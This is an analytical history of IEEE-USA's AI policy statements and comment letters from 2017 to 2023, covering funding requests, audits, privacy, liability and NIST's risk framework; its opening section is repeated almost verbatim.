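# IEEE-USA position statements on artificial intelligence research, development and regulation

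## IEEE-USA and its first AI statement, 2017 to 2018

IEEE-USA is the arm of IEEE, the international engineering society, that represents its US members on public policy. It lobbies Congress and answers federal agencies' requests for comment, and since 2017 it has issued a series of formal recommendations on artificial intelligence. In its bylaws, IEEE (2022) lists IEEE-USA as one of six "major boards" that answer to the parent society's directors, and charges it with representing IEEE's professional interests before US government bodies. IEEE-USA can only ask the government to act, while another of the six boards, the IEEE Standards Association, has a worldwide remit to develop and approve technical standards that companies can build to.

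In its *RFI Response* (2018), a letter to federal research officials, IEEE-USA said it spoke for approximately 180,000 of the more than 450,000 IEEE members worldwide. In its *Response to the AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), it put the number at approximately 150,000. Neither letter explains the difference. Membership may have fallen, or IEEE-USA may have changed how it counts.

A position statement, a set of policy recommendations adopted by the Board of Directors, is the most authoritative document IEEE-USA can issue. According to IEEE-USA, a committee of volunteers with expertise in the subject first drafts the text, or reviews someone else's draft, and approves it. The Vice President of Government Relations and the Government Relations Council then review it, followed by a communications review and a board vote. If the subject involves another part of IEEE, as AI involves the Standards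 Association, the drafters consult that part. The IEEE policies in force when the first AI statement appeared also required a global committee to review each statement before release, partly to ensure that it did not contradict the parent society (IEEE, 2017).

A comment letter is a reply to a federal agency's public request for input, and it applies the position statements to the agency's questions. Under the same policies, a letter must rest on an approved statement except in unusual cases, but it needs only the approval of the unit's chief officer, so it is much quicker to produce. IEEE-USA also draws up a shorter, vaguer priority list for each yearly session of Congress. The AI entries in IEEE-USA's *Priority Issues* (2023) and *Priority Issues* (2025) open with the same promise to support "coordinated federal policies" on safety, privacy, cybersecurity and intellectual property.

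IEEE's *Related Initiatives & Committees* describes the board's positions as the consensus viewpoint of its US members, but no step in the approval process involves polling them. The disclaimer that IEEE requires at the foot of each statement is more modest and, I think, more accurate. It describes the text as the considered judgment of a group of members with expertise in the field.

### The 2017 statement

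## IEEE-USA and its first AI statement, 2017 to 2018

IEEE-USA is the arm of IEEE, the international engineering society, that represents its US members on public policy. It lobbies Congress, answers federal agencies' requests for comment and, since 2017, has issued formal recommendations on artificial intelligence. In its bylaws, IEEE (2022) lists IEEE-USA as one of six "major boards" that answer to IEEE's directors, and charges it with representing IEEE's professional interests before US government bodies. IEEE-USA can only ask a government to act, whereas another of the six boards, the IEEE Standards Association, has a worldwide remit to develop and approve technical standards that companies can build to.

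In its *RFI Response* (2018), a letter to federal research officials, IEEE-USA said it spoke for approximately 180,000 of the more than 450,000 IEEE members worldwide. In its *Response to the AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), it gave the number as approximately 150,000. Membership may have fallen in between, or IEEE-USA may have changed how it counts.

A position statement is the most authoritative document IEEE-USA can issue. It is a set of policy recommendations that the Board of Directors has adopted. According to IEEE-USA, a committee of volunteers with expertise in the subject drafts the text, or reviews someone else's draft, and approves it. The Vice President of Government Relations and the Government Relations Council then review it, followed by a communications review and a board vote. If the subject concerns another part of IEEE, as AI concerns the Standards Association, the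 drafters also consult that part. Under the IEEE policies in force when the first AI statement appeared (IEEE, 2017), a global committee also had to review each statement before release, partly to make sure that it did not contradict the parent society.

A comment letter responds to a federal agency's public request for input by applying the position statements to the agency's questions. Under the same policies, a letter must be based on an approved statement except in unusual cases, but it needs approval only from the unit's chief officer. IEEE-USA also writes a priority list for each yearly session of Congress, which is broader and gives less detail about how to achieve its goals. *Priority Issues* (2023) and *Priority Issues* (2025) both have an AI entry that opens with the same promise to support "coordinated federal policies" on safety, privacy, cybersecurity and intellectual property.

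No step in the approval process polls the members, although IEEE's *Related Initiatives & Committees* describes the board's positions as the consensus viewpoint of IEEE's US membership. The disclaimer that IEEE requires at the foot of each statement is more modest and probably more accurate. It describes the text as the considered judgment of a group of members with expertise in the field.

### The 2017 statement

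"Artificial Intelligence Research, Development and Regulation" was IEEE-USA's first AI statement. A temporary committee, the Artificial Intelligence Ad Hoc Policy Committee, produced it. Two secondhand accounts describe its content: a short summary on IEEE's global policy site, and an article by Clifford Lau, a committee member, in IEEE-USA InSight, the organization's online magazine.

Lau dates the statement to 2017, but IEEE-USA dated it to 2016 in its 2018 letter to federal officials. Lau is almost certainly right. The letter's footnote links to a file called AI0217 in a web folder for October 2017, and IEEE-USA also misattributed a source in the letter, crediting Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence to the White House's National Science and Technology Council. The year matters a little because, under IEEE policy, a position statement lapses on December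 31 after the third anniversary of its approval unless the board renews it or sets another date, so a statement from 2017 would have run to the end of 2020 by default.

IEEE summarizes the statement as four priorities for US policy:

- a workforce of well-qualified AI personnel, available to government, industry and universities;
- enough research funding to keep the United States in the lead;
- effective regulation that protects public well-being "while fostering a robust AI industry";
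- public understanding of the rewards and risks.

IEEE's European policy group put out a statement at about the same time. Like IEEE-USA, it wanted expertise in government, bigger research budgets and public trust. Only IEEE-USA put the word "regulation" in both its title and its list, despite the United States' reputation for leaving industry alone. In place of the item on regulation, the European group asked EU institutions and member states to align their strategies, and called for a policy on intellectual property, certification and standards.

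The priority was meant to be fairly mild. It combines regulation and industrial growth in a single sentence but does not specify what regulators should do when the two conflict. The board was still trying to balance them six years later in IEEE-USA's *Effective Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

### Why an engineering society wanted regulation

Lau explained the reasoning in an IEEE-USA InSight article, where he argued that oversight would serve the industry as much as the public. People will adopt AI only if they trust it, he wrote, and their trust depends on whether the federal government addresses safety and privacy and helps workers who lose their jobs find other good ones. If the government neglects these issues, he warned, a conspicuous failure becomes likely, and legislators then respond with bad laws that may stifle a whole industry or protect nobody. He cited the fatal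 crash of a Tesla in partially automated mode as the kind of event that could set the technology back many years.

This is a sensible argument about timing, because rules that experts draft calmly before an accident will probably be better than rules that legislators draft in a hurry after one. It is much less helpful about what the rules should contain. Lau observed that risks differ by field, so a wrong diagnosis, a bad stock trade and a fault in the electric grid need separate treatment, and he wanted federal agencies to understand those differences and issue guidance. He also thought international agreements might be necessary for autonomous weapons, which he feared could start an arms race. But he did not say which civilian systems should need testing before sale, who should pay when one does harm, or what a company should have to disclose.

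His comments on trade clearly show a commercial motive. He cited a Bank of America Merrill Lynch forecast that the domestic AI market would reach $70 billion by 2020, and added that American firms' access to foreign markets would depend on harmonized international safety standards. The argument may be right, but it also served the interests of a society with a standards association.

Public panic was a second worry, alongside too little oversight. Lau complained of "ill-informed ideas" about killer robots and AI taking over the world, and warned that they could produce policy based more on Hollywood than on what the technology could do. AI's showpieces at the time were IBM's Watson winning at *Jeopardy!* and a Google program beating a human champion at Go. In support, Lau quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought it a mistake to worry about "malevolent AI anytime in the next few hundred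 years". Brooks argued that people mistake rapid progress in one aspect of AI for progress toward "sentient volitional intelligence", which is enormously harder.

This is a thin basis for setting aside an entire class of risk. Lau quotes Brooks's conclusion and one sentence of diagnosis but gives no evidence for the figure of a few hundred years. The argument also concerns machines with feelings and a will of their own, but a system without sentience or malice can do serious damage by competently pursuing an objective that its designers specified badly. Lau partly recognizes this when he asks elsewhere in the article whether people would have a "kill switch" for autonomous machines that learn and make entirely independent decisions. That question is about control rather than Hollywood scenarios, but he doesn't answer it.

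His account of the workforce has held up better. He reported that companies and universities agreed the federal government lacked the level of technical skill needed to govern AI well. He also said that economists expected AI to destroy some jobs and create others, but that nobody knew the ratio. He knew of no American study of workers' fears comparable to a recent one from Japan, which found that people over 50 worried most.

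### The 2018 letter makes the priorities concrete

Priorities this general don't commit anyone to much. The first real test of what IEEE-USA wanted came in the fall of 2018, when the government invited comments on updating its 2016 National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan. NITRD, the federal program that coordinates agencies' spending on networking and information technology research, collected the replies. IEEE-USA sent seven pages on October 26, signed by its president, Sandra L. Robinson.

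On the workforce, IEEE-USA proposed national academic centers of excellence built around apprenticeships and on-the-job training, with a large role for community colleges. Its model was Northern Virginia Community College, which had run an apprenticeship program with Amazon Web Services and technology boot camps for veterans leaving the Marine Corps. Within government, it wanted new permanent posts for AI specialists and more support for programs that bring in outside experts temporarily. To fill the gap that Lau had noticed, it proposed that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics together measure how AI affects firms' productivity, which firms invest in it, and how far it replaces or complements human labor.

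According to IEEE's summary, the 2017 statement aimed for the public to understand the rewards and risks of AI. In the later letter, IEEE-USA asked for the public to have a say. It wanted the research strategy to reflect the views of labor, civil society, universities, standards bodies and business, and it warned against letting the few people with technical knowledge decide matters that affect the rights and livelihoods of the many. It recommended the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights as a framework, including the principle that companies must not willingly supply AI to people who will use it to violate human rights. This is surprisingly strong for a trade-minded document, though IEEE-USA did not use the letter to ask Congress to write any of it into law.

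#### The money

In its boldest request, IEEE-USA asked the government to double NITRD's research budget for robotics and intelligent systems in fiscal 2020, "with a target of $1 billion in 5 years".

The letter gives no starting figure. The closest figures are in Lau's article in IEEE-USA InSight, which lists $225 million for fiscal 2016, or 5 percent of all NITRD spending, and a planned $220.5 million for fiscal 2017. The planned cut of $4.5 million, or 2 percent, annoyed Lau. He wrote that the government should greatly increase the amount because China, Japan and Europe were all investing.

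The request would have raised annual spending to $1 billion by fiscal 2025, about four and a half times the 2017 plan. If the budget had stayed at $220.5 million until 2019 and then doubled to $441 million in fiscal 2020, it would have had to grow by nearly 18 percent a year for the next five years to reach that target. Five percent of NITRD's budget was $225 million, so the total was about $4.5 billion. If the rest of that budget had not changed, the share for robotics and intelligent systems would have risen from a twentieth to almost a fifth.

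IEEE-USA must have meant the $1 billion target as an annual rate rather than a five-year total, because five years at the 2017 level already comes to $1.1 billion.

Two things weaken the request. IEEE-USA presented it as an example of the non-defense investment the country needed to match new Pentagon programs such as the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, but then named the Department of Defense first among the agencies that should share the money. The $225 million also understates federal spending on AI research, because the robotics line did not cover all of it, and IEEE-USA said only that "much" of the dedicated work took place under NITRD. IEEE-USA also had an ordinary and open self-interest in the request, since many of the members it wrote for do AI research for a living, as the letter's first page makes clear.

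In the rest of the funding section, IEEE-USA asked for a "significantly" larger budget for the National Science Foundation's computing directorate, with increases for at least five more years, and asked that high-performance computing get priority, but gave no amounts. The idea of a shared national pool of computing for researchers, later known as NAIRR, does not appear. IEEE-USA was more specific about research subjects, listing AI that withstands attack, methods to explain and verify deep neural networks, defenses against deepfakes, and learning theories that capture cause and effect as well as correlation.

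Federal spending on AI research rose, but a change in the official accounts makes it hard to check whether IEEE-USA's target was met. NITRD's budget supplement for fiscal 2020 was the first to give a separate total for AI research across the civilian agencies, and it put the request at roughly $970 million. Although this was close to IEEE-USA's $1 billion target five years early, it does not show that the old robotics line doubled, because it was a request to Congress and included a great deal of work outside that line. It is fair to conclude that the government moved in the direction IEEE-USA wanted, for reasons that had at least as much to do with competition from China as with any comment letter.

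#### The interagency panel

IEEE-USA counted at least 16 federal agencies that governed sectors of the economy affected by AI. It asked for a panel to coordinate them, with advice from universities, standards organizations and industry. The panel would make recommendations on the level of investment, public engagement, the economy and national security, safety assurance and legal questions. IEEE-USA suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would be an effective lead.

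The choice of NIST suggests that IEEE-USA did not think "effective regulation" required enforcement powers. NIST measures things and helps write voluntary standards, but it has no general power to order a company to do anything. The panel would have had none either, since its job was to recommend. IEEE-USA also suggested that agencies try out AI policies first on inherently governmental work, such as algorithms in criminal justice, to avoid burdening private firms. The seven-page letter proposed no new duty that a regulator could enforce against a private developer. This is defensible, since NITRD had asked about research strategy, but of the four priorities of 2017, regulation was the least developed in the letter.

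Coordination was not a new idea. The White House already had a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which NITRD named in its disclaimer before the published replies. IEEE-USA did not mention the committee or explain how its own panel would differ.

Congress gave coordination a permanent legal basis a little over two years later. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021 as part of the annual defense authorization act, provided for an interagency committee on AI, a White House office to support it, and a separate advisory committee of outside experts. This structure is close to the one IEEE-USA had described, but the leadership is different. The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy co-chairs the interagency committee with a representative of the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation or the Energy Department,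 which take yearly turns. NIST is part of Commerce, so it has at most an indirect claim on one of those turns. Congress instead gave NIST the task of writing a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which suited it better. IEEE-USA and the Standards Association commented together on the framework's first draft in April 2022.

IEEE-USA asked for a coordinating body when one was already on its way. Many other organizations wanted one too, and nothing links the Act to IEEE-USA's letter.

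#### Permission to test other people's systems

IEEE-USA also made a request that required no funding. It wanted the government to remove legal risks for outsiders who examine proprietary AI systems for unfairness, security flaws and invasions of privacy. It named the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to get around the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software.

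Neither law mentions AI auditing, but both can be read broadly enough to restrict it. A researcher who suspects that a hiring website ranks women below equally qualified men could open matched fictitious accounts and compare the results, but this would probably breach the site's terms of use. If breaching the terms counts as exceeding authorized access, the experiment may be a crime. If the researcher has to get past encryption to inspect the ranking software, the copyright law also applies. IEEE-USA complained that some readings of federal law had made illegal in cyberspace "what has long been legal in physical space". It gave no example, but the obvious one is the housing test, in which matched applicants of different races ask a landlord about the same apartment.

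This is a better proposal than the panel. An outside tester can find a fault that the developer has missed or has reason to keep quiet about, and IEEE-USA's other aims, including accountability and transparency, depend on someone being able to inspect the systems. Private companies would also have to tolerate scrutiny, if nothing more. IEEE-USA did not propose wording for a fix or say whether Congress should amend the statutes or prosecutors should refrain from charging testers. It also did not say what a tester would owe a company in return, such as a private warning before publication.

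The law has since moved partway toward protecting this research. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the computer fraud statute narrowly, holding that a person allowed into part of a computer system does not violate the statute merely by using that access for an improper purpose. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the statute over good-faith security research. Both changes help, but "security research" describes hunting for software vulnerabilities better than testing for racial bias, and the department's policy does not stop a company from suing. Researchers also sought a copyright exemption to probe generative AI systems for bias and other harmful output, but in 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against it. The Office accepted that the research was worth doing but found that the obstacles researchers described, such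 as account suspensions, came mostly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption from the anti-circumvention rule would not change.

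## Trust, privacy and democratic use, 2020 to 2021

IEEE-USA began adopting narrower statements before its 2017 statement was due to lapse. Between July 2020 and November 2021, its board approved at least four, on trust, governance, privacy and democracy. The committee behind them had dropped "ad hoc" from its name and become the AI Policy Committee.

IEEE-USA also came to support more regulation. By late 2021 it wanted legal duties for private companies, and ten of the bullet points in one three-page statement begin with "Require".

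### The trust statement

The main recommendations in the July 2020 statement, "Artificial Intelligence: Accelerating Inclusive Innovation by Building Trust", are about proving that AI is trustworthy, though the title sounds like a campaign to make the public more comfortable with it.

*Trustworthy Evidence for Trustworthy Technology*, a 2022 paper by Jeanna Matthews, Hedin and Marc Canellas, helped to explain the position statements. Matthews was then co-chair of the AI Policy Committee, and Canellas was a former chair. The paper quotes the statement's central demand that high-risk AI systems pass independent verification and validation, following the IEEE 1012 standard, before deployment. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. Auditors should then return at intervals to examine the operators as well as the software.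 Government bodies should publish the reports on their own high-risk systems.

In October 2020, the committee explained what it meant by trust in comments on a NIST draft about explainable AI. The IEEE Standards Association submitted them with its own comments (IEEE SA, 2020). The committee objected to the assumption that users need to be convinced to trust AI. It wrote that many AI systems do not deserve trust, and that designers should find ways to tell people when not to rely on their systems. The aim was to "calibrate" trust, so that people's confidence matches what the system can do. A doctor makes avoidable mistakes by either ignoring a good diagnostic program or following a bad one.

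"Inclusive innovation" is a looser idea. Matthews and colleagues cite the statement for the view that ethical design makes society more equitable and encourages the public to take part, so the phrase seems to cover both who benefits from AI and who has a say in it. They also cite its advice that organizations buy and run only systems that follow *Ethically Aligned Design*, IEEE's book of principles. The society was therefore recommending its own work both as the source of values and, with IEEE 1012, as the test.

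IEEE-USA's most concrete proposals concerned secrecy. It said that intellectual property should not shield a company from the limited disclosure needed to judge whether its system is effective, fair and safe. It also said that in legal disputes, courts should allow disclosure under a protective order, which restricts who may see the material and how they may use it. Matthews and colleagues give the engineering reason for disclosure, which is that a tester who can only enter inputs and look at outputs will not always trigger a fault, so somebody usually has to read the source code.

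In *State v. Pickett* (2021), prosecutors relied on a program called TrueAllele to interpret a mixed DNA sample, and the defense wanted to examine its code. A New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure under a protective order, much as IEEE-USA had recommended. However, access to thousands of lines of code is of little use to a defendant who cannot pay for an expert to review them.

IEEE-USA also did not accept published research as a substitute. In a November 2021 letter to NIST about DNA mixtures, quoted by Matthews and colleagues, it pointed out that a journal's reviewers have no access to the deployed system and judge only whether a paper deserves other scientists' attention. The conditions in a criminal case may also go well beyond those in the published studies.

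In its trust statement, IEEE-USA also recommended that governments not buy AI that vendors shield from independent checks and public review. This may be the better tool because it works before a system has harmed anyone, and an agency can write the condition into a contract without waiting for Congress.

### The first governance statement

IEEE-USA issued its first "Effective Governance of Artificial Intelligence" in June 2021. According to a summary by NIGP (2023), an association of public purchasing officials, the recommendations fell into three groups:

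- an AI-capable public and workforce, through public understanding, education, retraining and more technical expertise inside government;
- legal and diplomatic frameworks, including reliable law and international cooperation;
- the technical development of safe and ethical systems, through investment, better testing, work on vulnerabilities and consensus standards.

This was the general statement of the set, and it addressed the same topics as the four priorities of 2017, plus diplomacy. IEEE-USA changed their order in the 2023 revision, putting technical development first and governance frameworks last.

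### Privacy, equity and justice

IEEE-USA's *Privacy, Equity, and Justice in Artificial Intelligence*, which the board adopted in November 2021, begins by criticizing American privacy law. Congress has legislated sector by sector, with separate laws for health and financial records, but phones and apps collect or infer health, financial and biometric information that neither law covers. The states have added data breach laws and, in some cases, broader privacy laws.

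IEEE-USA wanted Congress to replace this patchwork with comprehensive data protection. Companies would have to limit what data they collect and how they use it, keep it accurate and secure, and give people clear notice and a real chance to refuse. People could see, store and delete their data, including the behavioral records that recommendation systems use, and opt out of tracking.

The rest of the statement deals with what AI systems do with the data. IEEE-USA wanted the law to require transparency about training data, and to permit and require independent checks, for critical uses, which it listed as employment, credit, criminal justice, health and the allocation of public resources. In 2018 it had only wanted outsiders to be safe from prosecution when they tested a system, but now it wanted developers to have to give them access.

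#### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies for a car loan and an automated system turns her down. The lender bought the scoring model from a software company. The model uses records from a data broker, which has attached a stranger's unpaid debt to her name.

Under IEEE-USA's proposals, her rights would begin before she applied, because the broker would have to meet data quality standards and let her inspect her file. But few people check a file at a company they have never heard of, so she would probably discover the problem only after the refusal.

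The system would then have to produce an explanation that people can examine. The privacy statement does not define a good explanation, but the committee had listed five types in its comments to NIST, which were part of IEEE SA's submission. She would learn from a rationale explanation, in plain language, that her application failed because of the unpaid debt. A responsibility explanation would identify who runs the system and whom to contact for a human review, and a data explanation would show which records it used. The other two types, which would matter more to a regulator or a journalist, cover the evidence that the system is accurate and secure, and its effects on her and on society.

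She could now challenge the debt and send proof that it is not hers. IEEE-USA wanted human teams to investigate such errors and give "timely" responses, but it set no deadline. If she had meanwhile lost a job that required a car because of the refusal, she could seek compensation, because the statement calls for civil liability along the AI supply chain. The broker that supplied the false record, the software company whose model relied on it and the lender that chose them both could all be liable. Congress would have to decide how to divide liability among them and whether she must prove negligence.

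The borrower already has some of these rights. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to give specific reasons for a refusal, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her obtain the credit report behind it and dispute errors. Credit is among the better regulated uses on IEEE-USA's list, and the proposals would do more for a job applicant whom screening software rejects without explanation. The borrower would mainly gain independent scrutiny of the model and a clearer claim against the company that made it.

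IEEE-USA asked only for human investigation after something has gone wrong, so she would not gain a right to have a person make the original decision. European data protection law, which IEEE-USA praised for changing companies' behavior around the world, does include a qualified right not to be subject to purely automated decisions of this kind.

#### Which measure of fairness?

She might also suspect that the system has a disparate impact, meaning that it looks neutral but produces worse outcomes for people like her. IEEE-USA wanted the government to "establish and mandate metrics and standards" for fairness, privacy, safety and security. It recognized that accuracy and avoiding bias can conflict, and said that the two need to be balanced.

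But measures of fairness also conflict. For example, a lender might have 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, where 800 in the first group and 600 in the second would repay a loan. If its system approves 90 percent of those who would repay and 20 percent of those who would not in both groups, its error rates are equal. But it approves 760 people in the first group and 620 in the second, and about 5 percent of those approved in the first group default, compared with about 13 percent in the second.

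This system would satisfy a regulator who required equal error rates, but not one who required equal approval rates or equal repayment rates among approved borrowers. No useful system can meet all three requirements as long as the groups repay at different rates. A regulator who mandates one metric is therefore choosing who bears the errors. IEEE-USA did not name a metric or an agency to choose one.

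#### Manipulation

The last part of the privacy statement concerns systems that have enough information about a person to exploit moments when they are vulnerable, for example by suggesting addictive substances or conspiracy theories. IEEE-USA wanted companies to disclose why a person is seeing a suggestion, who paid for it, and whether they are talking to a human or an AI. Anyone paying for content or advertising would have to verify their identity, and platforms would have to actively counter harmful manipulation.

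The disclosure rules are clear enough to enforce, but "harmful manipulation" needs a definition, since most advertising tries to change what people want. IEEE-USA also cited no research for its claim that YouTube's autoplay feature "enables seamless radicalization of viewers", and a 2023 study in *Science Advances* by Annie Chen and colleagues casts doubt on that claim. It found that people who watched extremist channels on YouTube had mostly subscribed to them or followed links from elsewhere, and that the site rarely recommended such videos to anyone else.

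### Democratic use

The board adopted IEEE-USA's *Democratic Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) in the same month. The statement addresses some of the same issues in milder language. More of its recommendations are to invest, partner or encourage, and only three bullet points begin with "Require". The main concern is that online platforms' recommendation systems create echo chambers and spread extremism and falsehood.

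IEEE-USA asked for transparency standards that would let users understand why they saw particular content, especially when a commercial or foreign organization was behind it. It also wanted to limit the personal data that foreign-operated platforms could collect about Americans, to prevent finely targeted propaganda. Congress later addressed the same concern more bluntly with an April 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban in the United States.

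A section on intellectual property covers patent abuse in international standards, foreign theft of technology, and large numbers of low-quality documents that could overwhelm the US patent office. These are common concerns for an engineering society, but they have little to do with democracy.

The firmest request is that platforms be required to give researchers and the public the data they need to judge the extent of manipulation for themselves, subject to privacy restrictions. This is a sensible priority because nobody outside a company can tell whether the other rules are working without that data. The European Union has since given approved researchers a legal right to data from the largest platforms. American senators introduced a bill with a similar aim, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, in December 2021, but it did not pass.

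IEEE-USA also recommended that government, industry and universities form partnerships to monitor misinformation, within constitutional limits. Critics called such partnerships censorship by proxy, and federal policy has since moved away from them. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump signed an order against federal involvement in restricting Americans' speech.

#### False messages and free expression

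That dispute was already implicit in the statement's section on content moderation. IEEE-USA promised that its proposals would not affect anyone's right to free expression. It then asked the government for guidelines on moderation policies that limit fake accounts that amplify messages at scale, harmful deepfakes that mimic real people without consent, and the spread of messages that are "factually incorrect or carefully crafted to manipulate and mislead".

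Limits on fake accounts and deepfakes are fairly easy to reconcile with the promise, because they deal mainly with impersonation and a moderator can enforce them without judging whether an opinion is true. Congress addressed part of the deepfake problem in the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

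The limit on false messages is much harder to defend. Because of the "or", it covers honest mistakes as well as deliberate deception. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and most of the justices rejected the idea that falsehood alone puts speech outside the First Amendment. A binding federal rule against incorrect messages would very probably fail in court. Voluntary guidelines would be legally safer, but platforms could ignore them, and if officials pressed hard enough for compliance, the guidelines would raise the same constitutional problem.

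Someone would also have to decide what is incorrect. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the COVID-19 virus was man-made. It stopped in May, as scientists and the US government took the possibility of a laboratory origin more seriously. A guideline in force that winter would have given federal backing to a judgment that Facebook abandoned within four months.

A more generous reading is that IEEE-USA may have wanted platforms to leave a false post up for the author's followers but not promote it to millions of strangers. It wrote of limiting the ability to spread messages, and it wanted stricter rules for accounts with larger audiences. This approach would limit how far a platform spreads posts while leaving people free to speak, but IEEE-USA did not draw that distinction itself. Somebody would also still have to label the post false.

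IEEE-USA wanted a rule that platforms not rely exclusively on AI to detect harmful content, because its accuracy is limited. The rule makes more sense as a guarantee that a person will hear appeals, much like the human investigators in the privacy statement, since a literal reading would prohibit ordinary spam filters.

The two November statements are also in tension over identity verification. In the privacy statement, IEEE-USA asked for baseline standards for verifying identity when people open accounts, which would help against the fake accounts it raised as a concern in the democracy statement. But a platform that verifies its users has to collect more personal information about them, and anonymous speakers lose some protection.

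### Maryland and the missing federal law

The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2022) shows that Jeanna Matthews filed both November statements with her written testimony in support of Senate Bill 11, "Workgroup on Online Consumer Personal Information Privacy". She also testified in person before the Senate Finance Committee on January 26, 2022. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, opposed the bill. By March 30 the bill had reached a committee of the House of Delegates, the state's other chamber.

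This use of the privacy statement was slightly awkward, because in it IEEE-USA complained that a patchwork of state and federal laws lacked coherence. Maryland later added another law to the patchwork, the Maryland Online Data Privacy Act. The governor signed it in May 2024, as EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, noted in testimony to the same Senate committee.

Congress came closest to granting IEEE-USA's request in July 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act 53 to 2. The bill would have limited data collection and made large companies assess the risks of their algorithms, but the full House never voted on it. The main disputes were over whether the bill should override stronger state laws, especially California's, and how far individuals should be able to sue. A successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, stalled in June 2024 when House leaders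 canceled a committee session on it.

IEEE-USA had taken a side on lawsuits by calling for civil redress. It had not said whether federal law should override state laws, although it criticized the patchwork of state laws and praised California's in the same footnote. As of late 2026, there still appears to be no comprehensive federal privacy law, and about twenty states have their own.

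## The revised governance statement, 2022 to 2023

In April 2022 IEEE-USA and the IEEE Standards Association sent joint comments on the first draft of NIST's voluntary risk framework. The draft let each organization decide which risks deserved attention. NIST had mentioned "implementation tiers" in an earlier concept paper but left them out of the draft. IEEE-USA asked NIST to restore them and to base each tier on how a system can affect people. The strictest risk management would apply to systems that affect life, well-being and liberty, with another level for those that affect substantial opportunities. IEEE-USA suggested borrowing the levels in IEEE 1012, the society's standard for verification and validation.

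IEEE-USA also wanted organizations to record how they weighed each risk. It wanted NIST to advise them on whether to deploy a system at all, perhaps with red lines for technologies that could do severe and lasting damage. Seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it said that foundation models, which can perform many different tasks, needed their own kind of evaluation because their inputs are unpredictable. NIST had drawn an AI system's stakeholders as a set of rings, with developers at the center and the people about whom the system makes decisions in the outermost ring with the general public. IEEE-USA wanted to separate these last two groups, which seems right, since a prisoner whom a program scores for parole has much more at stake than a passerby.

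The Standards Association more bluntly called the draft's definition of risk too narrow. It wanted NIST to cover environmental damage, the retirement of old systems, whistleblowers and redress for people harmed.

NIST published the final framework in January 2023. It included procedures for retiring systems, an assessment of environmental impact and an explicit decision on whether deployment should proceed. In 2024 NIST added a companion document on generative AI. Many other organizations had commented, so IEEE can't take sole credit for these additions. NIST did not restore the tiers. IEEE-USA had also written that NIST "should require" organizations to document their reasoning, but the framework is voluntary.

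### Licensing as self-regulation

The same confusion between voluntary and compulsory measures is much worse in a letter of July 7, 2023. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked the public about forms of voluntary or mandatory oversight. In reply, IEEE-USA (2023) listed five policies under the single heading "Voluntary Self-Regulation". One was mandatory disclosure of algorithms, training data sources, conflicts of interest and potential biases. Another was registration and licensing for certain high-risk systems, to make sure they meet specific standards before deployment. The other three were tax breaks and grants, independent audits, and regulation tailored to each sector.

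Only the incentives and some kinds of audit belong under that heading. A company that needs a license to sell its product is not regulating itself. IEEE-USA may have meant that legal duties would support self-regulation, or a second heading may have been lost in editing. Another sign of haste is the letter's figure for IEEE-USA's membership, approximately 180,000, which dates from 2018. The board used "nearly 150,000" four months later, so the drafters had probably copied an old paragraph.

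Licensing was a popular idea that summer. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had proposed it to a Senate subcommittee in May. At the end of its letter, IEEE-USA warned that the owners of foundation models might promote rules that suit them and disadvantage new companies, a problem known as regulatory capture. Licensing is especially vulnerable to this because a large company can handle the fees and paperwork more easily than a startup. IEEE-USA did not connect the warning to its own recommendation.

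In the rest of the letter, IEEE-USA said that "significant government monitoring and enforcement" was urgently needed, including under existing consumer protection, competition and privacy laws. Because agencies have limited resources, it suggested that people harmed by irresponsible or fraudulent uses of AI might bring their own lawsuits, within limits, as they can under the Clayton Act, an antitrust law. It also raised the possibility of requiring large platforms to share their collected data with smaller competitors.

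### The November 2023 statement

IEEE-USA's board adopted the revised "Effective Governance of Artificial Intelligence" on November 17, 2023. The statement defines an AI system as a machine-based system, with some degree of autonomy, that pursues "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This closely follows a 2019 definition from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, which the OECD had replaced nine days before the board adopted the statement. The new OECD version adds "content" to the list of outputs, which plainly covers chatbots, and allows for objectives that nobody has explicitly set. IEEE-USA partly made up for the older wording by adding natural language processing and other tasks that traditionally required human intelligence. It also included automated decision systems, so a simple formula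 that ranks applicants for public housing could count as AI.

The recommendations fall into three groups: safe and competitive systems, the workforce, and governance frameworks. The first group contains most of the specific requests.

#### Liability and audits

IEEE-USA wanted Congress to pass legislation that holds "designers, developers, and/or deployers" accountable for harm to individuals and groups, and to prevent immunity from liability. The statement does not specify which immunity, but the obvious candidate is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. In 2023 it was unclear how courts would treat a chatbot's defamatory answer, which is composed by the company's own model rather than by a user. Two senators had introduced a bill that June to deny generative AI this protection.

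The "and/or" leaves open how to divide the cost of liability. A hospital that uses a diagnostic program against the developer's instructions is in a different position from one that follows them and still harms a patient. Later in the statement, IEEE-USA gave a different list of those who should share liability, "developers, owners, and implementers", but again did not say how to divide the cost.

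IEEE-USA also wanted the government to require organizations to audit their automated decision systems and document the effects on people inside and outside the organization. This requirement was broader than the checks it had sought in 2020 and 2021, which were limited to high-risk or critical uses. It was also weaker, because organizations could do the audits themselves and would not have to publish them.

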